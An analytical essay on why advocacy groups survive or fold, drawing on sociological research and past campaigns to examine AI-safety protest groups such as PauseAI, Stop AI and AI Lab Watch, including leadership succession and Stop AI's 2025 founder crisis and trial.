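Walker and McCarthy use "legitimacy" to mean acceptance by people whose support a group needs. Groups that belonged to a regional or national organising network were more likely to survive, mostly because membership brought them resources. Acceptance in a group's own neighbourhood had a sizeable effect on survival, though the statistical evidence for it was weak. It also had a drawback in poor neighbourhoods, where the people who trusted the group had little to give it.

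Studies agree to some extent on which tactics are associated with survival. Edwards and Marullo found that peace groups that lobbied state or local government were more likely to survive, while those that did electoral work for parties were less likely to. Walker and McCarthy found that community groups were less likely to close if they held public accountability sessions, meetings that help them build ties with local officials. A well-run group is more likely both to lobby and to survive, so these findings don't establish that lobbying keeps a group alive. They are still encouraging for AI groups that already spend much of their time writing to attorneys general and legislators.

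In a later article on the same three decades, Minkoff argues that growth in the number of organisations in a field first opens political space for new ones and then crowds it. Research on American labour unions had found that each additional union made unions in general more acceptable, until there were so many that they competed for the same members. AI groups might now be on either side of that turning point.

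### How survivors change their goals

In 1966, before resource mobilisation theory, Zald and Roberta Ash asked what happens to movement organisations after their initial growth. The usual answer, from Max Weber and Robert Michels, was that an organisation acquires offices and salaries, its leaders start to care more about keeping it going than about its cause, and its goals become milder.

Zald and Ash thought this was only one possible path. The outcome depends partly on public sympathy for the cause, how close the goal seems, and what the organisation demands of its members. An "inclusive" organisation asks for little more than a name and a small fee, while an "exclusive" one expects discipline and much of each member's life. When sympathy falls, the inclusive organisation loses members faster because they have other interests. The exclusive one keeps its members better but is more likely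 to split over doctrine.

Zald and Ash also described "becalmed" organisations, which have a secure place and a steady income but little prospect of reaching their goal soon. Their members lose interest and their leaders become cautious. An organisation that reaches its goal must close or find a new one, and people with jobs and friends in it have good reasons to find a new one. The American charity now called the March of Dimes raised money to fight polio, and after the vaccine arrived in 1955 it turned to birth defects.

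The surviving peace groups changed their goals between 1988 and 1992. In 1988, both the larger and the smaller groups had eliminating nuclear weapons among their top three goals. By 1992 neither did. Social justice was in the top three for both, and the environment had become a higher priority. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, which used the same two surveys, also describes a shift away from the two superpowers' nuclear weapons. Seven groups refused to fill in the 1992 form because they no longer saw themselves as part of the peace movement or had moved away from it. All these groups count as alive in a survival study, but anyone who had relied on one of them to follow nuclear policy would have had to find a replacement.

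Budget figures can mislead in the same way. Among the larger peace groups, the median budget rose from $85,000 in 1988 to $110,700 in 1992, even as the movement collapsed. Inflation alone would have raised it to about $101,000, and it may also have risen because the poorest groups disbanded and were no longer counted. Median membership fell from 1,500 to 1,000 over the same four years.

### A quiet group may not be a dead one

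The National Woman's Party in the United States had about 60,000 members in the last years of the campaign for women's votes, but only about 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952, of whom 200 were active. Newspapers treated feminism as a joke or an illness. In a 1989 study, the sociologist Verta Taylor argued that the party had been in abeyance, meaning that it was less active but had survived.

Taylor found that the party survived because it was small, centralised and hard to join, and because its members had committed most of their lives to it and to one another. They kept lobbying for equal rights with almost no public support. In 1964 they helped get a ban on sex discrimination into the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. Two years later, four of the ten signers of the National Organization for Women's first statement of purpose were party members.

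This continuity had drawbacks for the National Woman's Party. The leadership preferred a small vanguard and resisted attempts to recruit more widely. In 1947 some members rebelled against the party's leader, Alice Paul, whom they accused of treating them as common folk beneath her small elite. A group this closed may have no successors to whom it can pass on its knowledge.

Taylor's account makes survival harder to measure. Kim counts a group as dead if it was inactive in January 2010, and Colwell's team presumed a group was dead when letters to it were returned. Both rules are sensible, but both could miss a group in abeyance, which survives with little visible activity. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and describe a failed movement as in abeyance, which nobody can disprove while anyone involved is still alive. A claim of abeyance should rest on evidence an outsider can check,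 such as named people who still follow the subject and records they can produce on request.

Colwell and Bond name four organisations that had been the core of the peace movement since the First World War, including the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker body) and the War Resisters League. David Meyer, who studies protest movements, describes campaigns against nuclear weapons that returned periodically after the first alarm of the 1940s had faded. At least some organisers of each new campaign could therefore ask someone who remembered the previous one.

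### The Nuclear Freeze

The biggest of those campaigns began in 1980 with a short document by Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters in western Massachusetts backed the idea that November. Local organisers held a national conference in March 1981 and later set up a small coordinating office in St Louis.

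The freeze movement then grew rapidly. In June 1982, by some estimates, a million people marched to Central Park in New York for disarmament, and in November voters in eight states approved freeze proposals. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but within weeks it also voted to fund a new nuclear missile, the MX.

Activists in the nuclear freeze campaign disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted to elect sympathetic politicians, others preferred civil disobedience, and many local groups continued with public education. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. Membership and funding fell, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, a peace organisation founded in 1957. The merged organisation still exists as Peace Action.

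Pam Solo, a former senior staff member of the Freeze campaign, blamed much of its decline on the organisation. In Colwell and Bond's summary of her 1988 book, she lists power struggles among the leaders, poor coordination and communication, and too many activities without enough direction. But the campaign also faced a popular president and a public whose fear of war was easing. Kleidman (1994) compared the Freeze with two earlier American peace campaigns and argued that professional staff are likely to affect volunteers in several ways at once. That makes it hard to say that more professional management would have saved the campaign.

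It is also hard to say how far the Freeze failed. The historian Charles DeBenedetti thought that American peace activists after 1945 consistently failed to turn their effort into political influence, but Meyer credits the movement's campaigns with helping to restrain nuclear testing, some weapons systems and military spending. The organisation was at its weakest in December 1987, the year of the merger, when Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev began to do some of what it had wanted by signing a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.

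The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s left local groups with nothing to monitor once the marches were over. It had asked the United States and the Soviet Union for an agreement that they never made, so the groups had no terms against which to check either government's conduct. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development had the same weakness, because developers never agreed to the pause.

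### The Nestlé boycott

The campaign against infant-formula companies also began as a surge. In 1974 the British charity War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a pamphlet about the promotion of formula in poor countries. Mothers there often had to mix the powder with dirty water, or diluted it to make it last. A Swiss group translated the pamphlet under a title that accused Nestlé of killing babies. Nestlé sued for libel and won in 1976, but the judge told the company to reconsider its marketing, and the trial made the issue famous. In July 1977 the Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT) launched a boycott of Nestlé from Minneapolis.

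In October 1979 the World Health Organization and UNICEF invited companies and campaigners to a meeting on infant feeding in Geneva. Six of the campaign groups formed the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN) there. In May 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted a code for marketing breast-milk substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with only the United States voting against. Under the code, companies should not advertise to the public, give mothers free samples or put idealised pictures of babies on the tins.

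The code was a recommendation, and each country had to decide whether to make it law. But anyone who visited a clinic could see whether a company's posters were on the wall. Article 11 of the code also gave non-governmental organisations the job of telling manufacturers and governments about breaches. The American design for frontier AI gives outside groups no such role.

Nestlé promised to follow the code, and in 1984 the campaigners ended their boycott. As Zald and Ash would have expected, INFACT then found a new opponent, General Electric, which it boycotted over nuclear weapons. IBFAN kept working on infant formula. Its members continued to check hospitals and shops and found that companies were still giving maternity wards large free supplies. In 1988 campaigners restarted the boycott because of such reports.

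The network was still active more than three decades later. Its members compiled company-by-company reports of violations, and its documentation centre in Malaysia trained officials to draft national laws. In 2020 the World Health Organization, UNICEF and IBFAN reported jointly that 136 of 194 countries had put at least some of the code into law.

IBFAN kept finding violations while the world formula market grew enormously. IBFAN's persistence probably helped many countries pass laws, but it did not make companies comply everywhere. The nuclear Freeze movement faded within a decade, yet its supporters still saw a class of missiles destroyed.

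### How far the lessons reach AI groups

A survey of AI groups modelled on the peace surveys would record very few closures because the groups are so new. Even PauseAI, one of the older groups, was only three and a half years old in late 2026. A researcher who had followed 20 AI groups for three years would have seen between two and six close if they closed at the same yearly rates as the peace groups. A common rule of thumb is that an analysis needs about ten closures for each factor it includes, so the researcher could not separate the effect of money from that of age, let alone the effect of tactics.

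The comparison is also harder because Edwards and Marullo studied the peace movement as its main fear was fading, while AI groups gained recruits throughout the autumn of 2026. Characteristics that protect a group during a decline may not matter much during growth. Small peace groups had their worst years after the public lost interest, and AI groups have not faced a similar loss of interest.

Frontier AI developers also change faster than Nestlé did. A free tin of formula on a maternity ward was as easy to recognise in 1988 as in 1981, so an IBFAN volunteer could have used the same checklist for years. OpenAI changed its legal form and its safety framework within eight months, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX. A watchdog that compares this year's conduct with last year's promise first has to check whether the promise still applies and which company is now responsible for it. Long experience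 is therefore less useful to such a group than it was to IBFAN, unless someone keeps the records up to date.

The most serious difficulty is that defunct groups leave few records. About two-thirds of the smaller peace groups in 1988 had no federal tax status, so researchers relying on tax records would have missed them. Colwell could study them only because the directory's compilers had paid people in several regions to ask every peace group they knew about other groups. Histories are also biased toward survivors. Writers return to the Nestlé campaign because IBFAN still exists and can be interviewed. A fair test would include every campaign that won an international code at about that time, even those whose monitors gave up within two years.

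AI groups could avoid part of this problem with little work if somebody listed every group active now, with its founding date, budget and number of regular volunteers, and telephoned each one once a year. In 1992, one assistant, Michelle Markley, did most of that work for the peace researchers.

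## What happens when a group depends on one leader?

In its first months, The Midas Project had only one full-time employee, Tyler Johnston. Many young advocacy groups depend on one person in this way. That person has the idea, gives the interviews and knows the passwords, so the group lasts only if they stay or somebody else can take over.

The German sociologist Max Weber (d. 1920) gave the standard account of this kind of dependence. He distinguished three reasons why people accept someone's authority as rightful. Under legal authority, they obey whoever holds an office because rules say so. Under traditional authority, they obey whoever custom has put in charge. Under charismatic authority, they obey one person because they believe that person has exceptional qualities. Even a dull speaker has charisma in Weber's sense if his followers think he alone has understood what is coming, and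 he loses it when they stop thinking so.

Weber thought that charismatic authority was unstable. The leader has disciples instead of officials with fixed duties and salaries, and they tend to live on gifts, often in a shared household. Eventually the disciples want a secure income and position, and the leader fails or dies. The group then has to turn personal authority into something more ordinary, which Weber called routinisation. He listed several ways to find a successor. Followers can search for a person who shows certain signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama, or consult an oracle. The leader can name someone, the leader's closest staff can choose someone, or a relative can inherit. The group can also attach the leader's authority to an office, so that anyone it properly installs gains that authority, as a priest does through ordination. Most charities use a simple version of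 this, in which a board appoints a chief executive.

### What a founder holds

A founder's departure can deprive a group of several different things, which cause trouble at different speeds.

Control of the money is the most urgent problem. If only the founder can use the bank account, a quarrel can stop the group's work within hours. Donor trust takes longer to disappear. Donors who gave because they believed in the founder may not renew their support, but last year's grant can cover salaries for a while, so the group can look healthy for months after its income has stopped.

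Public attention is easier to replace, because a successor can build a following or arrive with one. Journalists call the founder because they already have the founder's number, so for a time after a change of leader, the group may do equally good work that nobody reports.

A founder's contacts are harder to hand over than a mailing list. A company employee who passes documents to a watchdog trusts a particular person there, and the founder may have promised never to reveal the employee's name, even to colleagues. After the founder leaves, the group keeps publishing but finds out less, and outsiders may not notice for a year or two.

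Legal standing depends on who is named as a party. The plaintiffs that sued five frontier developers in November 2026 are organisations, so the suit can continue if one of their directors resigns. If a founder is prosecuted, no one else in the group can take their place as defendant.

Finally, the founder has the right to define what the group stands for and what it refuses to do. While everyone accepts the founder's word, arguments about this end quickly. Once they no longer accept it, the group can split in ways that no treasurer or lawyer can repair. Two factions can each claim to be the real group, and a founder who leaves angry can tell the press that the others have betrayed the cause.

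A group can hand over a leader's responsibilities one at a time. A founder might give the accounts to a treasurer this year and keep giving interviews for another three years.

### Studies of founders who leave

People who advise charities talk about "founder's syndrome", in which a founder treats the organisation as personal property and can't give up control, but the evidence for it is limited. In 2002, Stephen Block and Steven Rosenberg looked for signs of the syndrome by comparing founders who ran non-profits with executives who had not founded theirs. Such a survey can show whether founders govern differently, but not what happens after they leave, because the founders surveyed are still in post.

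*Daring to Lead* (2011), a survey of more than 3,000 American non-profit executives, found that about two-thirds expected to leave within five years, but only 17% of the organisations had a written succession plan. Most of these executives were not founders, and the survey recorded expected departures, not actual ones. It is therefore better evidence of how few groups prepare for a leader's departure than of how much harm the lack of preparation does.

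Researchers at Bridgespan, a consultancy for non-profits, reported in 2018 that founders could often stay on usefully if everybody agreed on their new role, contrary to the usual advice that founders leave completely. The researchers worked with leaders of established organisations that had survived the change. Groups that collapsed when the founder left would have been much harder to interview.

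Heather Haveman and Mukti Khaire (2004) studied American magazines of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including those that failed as well as those that survived. They concluded that the effect of losing a founder depended partly on which jobs the founder had done and how strongly the magazine promoted a cause. Many of these magazines belonged to churches and reform movements, and a watchdog that relies on publishing has something in common with them. Magazines are not charities, though, and it would be unwise to apply the study's numbers to PauseAI.

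### Stop AI before the crisis

Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, moved from Seattle to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Guido Reichstadter came from Miami, leaving two teenage children behind. Both had been involved in PauseAI. In February 2024 Kirchner, then organising as "No AGI", worked with PauseAI's American branch on a legal protest outside OpenAI.

Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to break the law, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, would not allow it. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) quotes her as saying, "I kicked them out." The two men founded Stop AI the same year. It demanded a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, and was about as hostile to other critics of AI as to the companies. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a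 Stop AI protester who jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI themselves, and swore at the speaker and audience.

Three blockades followed in the autumn of 2024, two at the entrance to an OpenAI office and one on the road outside another. In a notice for supporters, Stop AI said that Kirchner and Reichstadter would go on trial over these in January 2025 and would use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. On Saturday 22 February 2025, before any trial took place, members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters while the offices were closed. Police detained several people, including Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

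Stop AI was mostly a small group who had once lived together in a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* (2025). Weber described disciples living in much the same way, but the rest of his description fits Kirchner only loosely. Because of the hunger strike outside Anthropic, Kirchner's co-founder was at least as well known as he was, and on 28 October 2025 the members elected a newer recruit, Matthew Hall (known as Yakko), as leader. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, called Hall the interim leader. By the time of the crisis, Hall therefore held the office of leader, though Kirchner had the standing of a founder.

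### The dispute of November 2025

The account of what happened inside the group comes mainly from Hall and Kaufmyn. Kirchner disappeared before anyone could publish his version, and no court has examined the alleged assault.

On Sunday 16 November the organisers met to plan a demonstration and argued about the wording of its message. Kirchner wanted to stress extinction, while Hall and some others wanted something more hopeful. The meeting fell apart and Kirchner left, saying he would carry out his idea alone. Hall says that Kirchner came to him that evening, demanded access to the group's funds and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she and Hall both say that she went with him to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion.

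According to Stop AI, Kirchner accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done. Hall says Kirchner also told him he had given up on nonviolence. Members called the police about what Kirchner might do, apparently without result, and the group expelled him.

The events of Friday 21 November are better documented. Shortly before four in the morning, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He failed to appear at a court hearing over the protests, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest in that case, not over the alleged assault. Colleagues found his home unlocked and empty, and warned the police and the AI companies. Just before eleven, someone called 911 to report a man allegedly threatening people near OpenAI's offices. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. A senior member of OpenAI's security team later wrote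 that there was no sign of an active threat.

Reports about weapons need the most caution. In a recording of police radio traffic, an officer or dispatcher says that the man may have bought weapons. Transformer wrote that Kirchner had assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI's own statement said only that he wanted access to funds and that the colleague he assaulted came to fear he might get a weapon. The group added that it had not believed he had one and knew of no specific threat.

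Taking authority from a founder can protect a group's assets but also drive the founder out. At Stop AI, Hall controlled the funds, so he could refuse Kirchner, and the group still had the money a week later. If Kirchner had been the only person with access, he could have emptied the account before anybody knew there was a dispute. But the election may also have helped cause the quarrel. Hall thought Kirchner felt betrayed when others in the group turned away from his message.

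### What it did to the court case

Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn all admitted that they had blocked OpenAI. They wanted a trial for the publicity. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people had considered whether AI threatened humanity with extinction. In early November, a member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre.

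At the hearing that Kirchner missed, the judge postponed the trial to 5 December. On 4 December, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away, and the trial was postponed again, to 29 January. Altman's lawyers were also fighting the subpoena, which a court threw out in December, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to Kirchner.

When a trial finally opened in 2026, Kaufmyn was the only defendant. Before it began, about 20 members stood with her on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came, according to its report, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). She partly blamed the short notice, since the court had ordered her to appear only the previous Thursday. Asked about Kirchner, whom nobody in the group had seen since November, she turned to the livestream camera and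 begged him to get in touch.

The jury heard the argument Stop AI had wanted it to hear. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence. In June the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The district attorney said in a statement that the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety "as a means to an end" (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026).

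The judge dismissed the business-interference count over free-speech concerns. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026) adds that she could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. The verdict surprised her and, she said, made her "disappointed in humans". She surrendered on 14 August, and sheriff's deputies handcuffed her outside the courthouse while supporters called for her release. NDTV, relaying a Guardian report, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who said she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Krueger runs Evitable, a non-profit that Stop AI counts as a loose ally, so he isn't a neutral observer.

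### What survived of Stop AI

By April 2026 Stop AI had five co-leaders. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that some members were anxious after a young man with no role in the group allegedly attacked Altman's home, but that this made nonviolent organising more important. The group posted that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025.

It is unclear what removal meant in Reichstadter's case. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, Reichstadter stood with her outside City Hall and spoke into the microphone, and Gazetteer SF called him the best-known activist "currently affiliated" with Stop AI. He may have come back, or he may have lost only his say in decisions. A small protest group can't practically keep someone off a public pavement, and reporters will continue to associate a founder with the group however its members have voted.

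The co-leaders also changed Stop AI's target. Kaufmyn said in June that the group was shifting its focus from the heads of AI companies towards the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's board of supervisors, whom she knew socially. The stay-away order gave her a practical reason to protest somewhere else, though she said the shift had begun before it. The new target may be easier to reach but no more useful, because a city board has no obvious power to stop a company from training a model.

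Stop AI remained active that summer. rf-news' *San Francisco*, a German report, lists it among the groups behind a march of about 350 people from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The police closed streets for the marchers and arrested nobody. There are few news reports after Kaufmyn's jail term in August, and it is unclear whether all five co-leaders still hold their roles.

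The organisation outlived the loss of both founders, at least into its second summer. It probably had little to lose, since it had no large staff, kept no long-running record of any company's promises and, according to Gazetteer SF, was struggling to win support in San Francisco. About 20 people came to each of two events, one before the trial and one after the sentence. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count from Kirchner's time, so we can't tell from these figures whether the group had shrunk.

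### PauseAI and Public Citizen

PauseAI changed its chief executive within about two weeks of the Stop AI crisis, and hardly anyone outside the movement noticed. In late November 2025, Transformer still described the founder, Joep Meindertsma, as the leader of PauseAI's international body. Around the start of December, PauseAI introduced his successor in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Fournes, a former machine learning engineer, had joined PauseAI in November 2023 and later ran its French branch. The branch's protests had appeared in about 30 French news articles, and some of his podcast interviews had passed 100,000 views. Clémence Peyrot, who had managed campaigns for an animal advocacy group, took over in France.

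Meindertsma stayed on at PauseAI, which lists him as chair of its three-person global board. A chief executive normally answers to the board, so he kept some formal control while Fournes took over the daily work and much of the public role. Fournes already had his own audience, which helped. In Weber's terms, PauseAI filled an office and also found a successor whom supporters had their own reasons to follow.

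The handover seems to have gone smoothly, but a year is a short time to judge it by. PauseAI marched in London the following February and grew fast in the autumn. Either might have happened under Meindertsma, because the marches depended on national branches with their own leaders and the autumn recruits were reacting to the news. A harder test would be a serious disagreement between Fournes and Meindertsma, the founder, who chairs his board.

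Public Citizen has continued for decades since its founder, Ralph Nader, stepped down as leader in 1980. Nader was among the most famous people in America when he founded it in 1971, and its early fundraising relied on his name. But other people ran its main branches from the start. Sidney Wolfe, a doctor, led its health research, and Alan Morrison set up its litigation group in 1972. By the time Nader stepped down, those branches had their own staff, expertise and contacts. Joan Claybrook, who had run its lobbying arm before heading the federal road safety agency, became president in 1982 and stayed until 2009. Robert Weissman succeeded her.

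Nader's reputation continued to affect Public Citizen long after he stepped down. Many Democrats blamed his presidential campaign for Al Gore's narrow defeat in 2000, and Public Citizen had to explain to angry supporters that he had not run the group for twenty years. Still, it joined the November 2026 lawsuit against the AI developers 46 years after he left. Few groups start with the advantage of a founder as famous as Nader, so Public Citizen is stronger evidence that groups can replace famous founders than little-known ones.

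### AI Lab Watch

A leader can hand over a project only if someone else is available to run it. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that listed things AI companies could do to make their systems safer and graded the companies on them. He had no organisation or funding behind him. In a discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he agreed that a scorecard designed to attract attention would need the backing of a credible organisation and scores from recognised experts. He thought making one himself would be costly, and expected someone else to "soon fill this niche pretty well".

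A year later, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he had rewritten the site's content from scratch, with design help from Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong. He wasn't very happy with the numerical scores and saw the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* describes a companion site that examined what companies claimed about their tests for dangerous capabilities. As far as he knew, this was "approximately the only analysis" of those tests, and he planned to add much more in June.

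Regular work on AI Lab Watch stopped, probably in the autumn of 2025. The last post appears to be *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), which compares the companies' positions on bills such as SB 53 and contains no farewell. Stein-Perlman's profile on a forum archive later listed the site under "Previously" and gave his current work as "Researching donation opportunities". In October and December 2025 he wrote about political donations and taxes on giving.

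He doesn't seem to have said why. My guess from the later posts is that he found something he thought more useful, and there is no sign of a quarrel or a threat from a company. One-person projects often end like this. The project had no board to appoint a successor and no employee who already knew how to do the scoring. The grades go out of date even if the pages stay online.

Still, the project was inexpensive. Stein-Perlman published two versions of a detailed scorecard in little more than a year, and no jobs or grant money were lost when he stopped. He might not have produced the second version if he had spent that year recruiting a board.

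### The case for strong leaders

Groups that depend on one person often exist only because that person did not wait for others. Meindertsma founded PauseAI two months after the 2023 pause letter, and Johnston had The Midas Project campaigning within months on a tiny budget. A committee of volunteers who had just met would probably have been slower.

A leader who can say no can also keep a group's position clear. When OpenAI's offices locked down in November 2025, PauseAI's American branch could say that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI began. Elmore had made that possible well over a year earlier, when she refused to let Kirchner and Reichstadter break the law under PauseAI's name. Her branch makes volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent, and bans protest signs with images of blood. If the decision had required a vote of all the volunteers, Kirchner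 and Reichstadter could have voted too, and their dispute with Elmore might have lasted for months.

People also tend to join a group more readily for its leader than for its formal structure. Hundreds of students applied to work for Nader in the late 1960s, before Public Citizen existed. In 2025, some of Stop AI's best publicity came from Reichstadter's hunger strike. A strong leader can also help a group through bad years, as Alice Paul probably did for the National Woman's Party.

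These advantages are largest when a group is young, and the costs mostly come later, so a founder who is good at starting things may reasonably decide that succession can wait. But nobody knows when a crisis will come. Stop AI, for example, elected a new leader less than three weeks before it needed one.

### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of a leader

To isolate the effect of losing a leader, economists have studied deaths, because they are often unrelated to how the leader's group was doing. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs who died, and found that their firms did much worse for years afterwards than similar firms. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, and found that economic growth tended to change after the death of an autocrat but not after the death of a democratic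 leader. That fits the idea that one person matters most where nobody else can overrule them, but findings about countries may not apply to a campaign group with 20 members.

None of the leaders in the AI cases left by chance. Kirchner left Stop AI amid an argument over strategy, an alleged assault and a criminal case, any of which could have hurt the group even if he had stayed. The group says Reichstadter also lost his position in 2025, so the effects of the two departures can't be separated. Meindertsma moved to the board of a growing organisation. Nader left behind a staff and many donors, while Stein-Perlman had neither.

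Stop AI and PauseAI differed in other ways before anyone left. Stop AI asked its members to risk jail, which most people won't do under any leader, while PauseAI asks them to stand on the pavement with an approved sign. That difference alone could explain why PauseAI's protests draw bigger crowds. The proposed yearly telephone survey of AI groups, which would record closures, could also record who runs each group and when that last changed. Researchers would need data on many departures, including uneventful ones, to tell how much the leader had mattered.

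## Do shared authority and written rules help a group last?

A group can depend less on one person by letting more people make decisions and by writing down how to make them. People who advise young charities tend to recommend both together, but the research covers three separate things. Centralisation describes whether binding decisions come from one point in the organisation or from several. Formal rules are written procedures on matters such as membership and spending. Breadth of leadership is the number of people who lead. These don't always go together, and a firm with detailed written rules can still have a single boss.

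### Two old warnings

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that organisation itself produces rule by a few. He knew the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest socialist party in the world, from the inside. The party preached equality, so it should have stayed democratic if any organisation could.

Michels argued that a party's thousands of members can't debate every decision, so they elect officials. The officials work on party business all day, learn the law and the accounts, and run the party newspapers. Ordinary members are tired after work, seldom come to meetings and are mostly grateful that someone else will do the job. An official who used to be a factory worker would have to go back to the factory if he lost his post, so he clings to it and becomes wary of putting the organisation that pays him at risk. Michels called this tendency towards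 rule by a few the iron law of oligarchy.

One exception is an American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described in 1956. Two organised parties had competed for office there for decades, and members regularly voted leaders out. The printers were unusually well placed to sustain this competition. They earned good wages, so a defeated leader could return to his trade without much loss, and they spent a lot of their free time together.

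Michels was worried about democracy, and his theory gives no reason to expect an organisation run by a few people to close. The officials he described had every motive to keep their organisations open, and the Social Democrats, his main example, still exist.

Freeman gave the opposite warning in "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", which began as a talk in 1970. Many women's liberation groups had rejected leaders and rules on principle. She argued that any group that meets regularly acquires a structure, whether its members admit it or not. A few friends who see each other outside meetings discuss the business beforehand and arrive already agreed. Newcomers can't tell who these people are or how to join them, and the group can't vote them out because it never elected them.

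Journalists make this worse. They want someone to quote, and if the group has chosen no spokesperson, they choose one themselves. Other members resent her for speaking on their behalf, but they never appointed her and so can't dismiss her. Freeman proposed seven remedies:

1. Give particular people authority over particular tasks, by a democratic procedure.
2. Make those people answer to the members who chose them.
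3. Spread authority among as many people as is reasonable.
4. Rotate tasks, though not so fast that nobody learns to do them well.
5. Allocate tasks by ability, interest and responsibility, and not by who is popular.
6. Pass information to everyone as often as possible.
7. Give members equal access to whatever the group needs, including skills. (Her example of a monopoly was a member whose husband owned the printing press.)

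Freeman thought a few similar people with one clear task could manage without shared authority and written rules if they talked constantly. The anarchist writer Cathy Levine replied that small informal groups were a strength of the women's movement and that Freeman wanted to copy the organisations its members had left.

PauseAI has experienced both problems to some degree. Until late 2025, about twenty people shaped its direction, and a different subset of them attended each meeting, so a new volunteer might well have been unsure who made the decisions. PauseAI then gave decision-making power to a small paid executive team, advised by a council of senior volunteers and chapter leads. That change fits Michels's argument that power in organisations tends to concentrate in a few leaders.

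### What researchers have found

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) is the best-known attempt to test these ideas on many groups. Gamson drew a random sample of 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice, and whether the people it spoke for gained any of the benefits it sought. He called a group bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, a membership list and at least three levels of hierarchy.

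Of the 24 bureaucratic groups, 17 (71%) won acceptance, compared with 8 of the other 29 (28%). The gap in actual gains was smaller, at 15 of 24 (62%) compared with 11 of 29 (38%). Chance is unlikely to explain the first gap, but in a sample this small it could produce the second about one time in ten. Centralised groups also did better, and Gamson attributed this largely to their lower risk of splitting into factions.

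Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same 53 groups in 1980 and concluded that organisation made no detectable difference. He separated the groups that wanted to remove people from power, nearly all of which failed, from the rest. He also recoded some outcomes and found that successful groups tended to win during wars, depressions and other national crises. Gamson defended his original coding, and the argument continued for years because anyone could reanalyse the data. In 1992 Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof found that avoiding factional splits and not trying to remove opponents from power mattered most. That suggests rules are useful mainly if they stop a quarrel from splitting the group.

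In 1988, Suzanne Staggenborg came closer than any of these people to measuring survival when she compared the histories of 13 organisations in the American movement for legal abortion. Some had formal procedures, a division of labour and rules for their local branches, while others made decisions as they went along. Volunteers and entrepreneurs usually started the groups, and paid professionals tended to formalise them later. The formal groups were better at surviving quiet periods, since a new director could take over existing routines. Their paid staff also had time to attend coalition meetings.

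The formal groups in Staggenborg's study mostly kept to lobbying and other conventional methods, and the informal ones invented more tactics. She found a similar pattern in a 1989 comparison of two feminist groups in Chicago. The local chapter of the National Organization for Women survived, while the looser Chicago Women's Liberation Union tried a much wider range of projects but dissolved in 1977, after eight years. These samples are small, and a group with enough money to hire a director also has enough to keep going. Staggenborg's histories show how procedures can help a group last, but they don't show how much of the difference was due to procedures.

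Kenneth Andrews and colleagues (2010) surveyed the volunteers who ran the roughly 400 local groups and chapters of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation. They measured how much outsiders turned to each group, how many members took part and how well it developed new leaders. Money and friendly surroundings helped, but the groups that did best had committed activists, strong programmes and leaders who worked together instead of each doing a separate job alone. All the groups operated under the same national rules, with an elected committee, so the rules cannot explain why some did much better than others.

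| Researchers | What they compared | What counted as doing well |
|---|---|---|
| Gamson; Goldstone | Formal rules and centralisation | Acceptance by opponents, and gains |
| Staggenborg | Formal procedures and paid leaders | Survival, tactics and coalition work |
| Andrews and colleagues | How leaders worked together under the same rules | Recognition, participation and new leaders |

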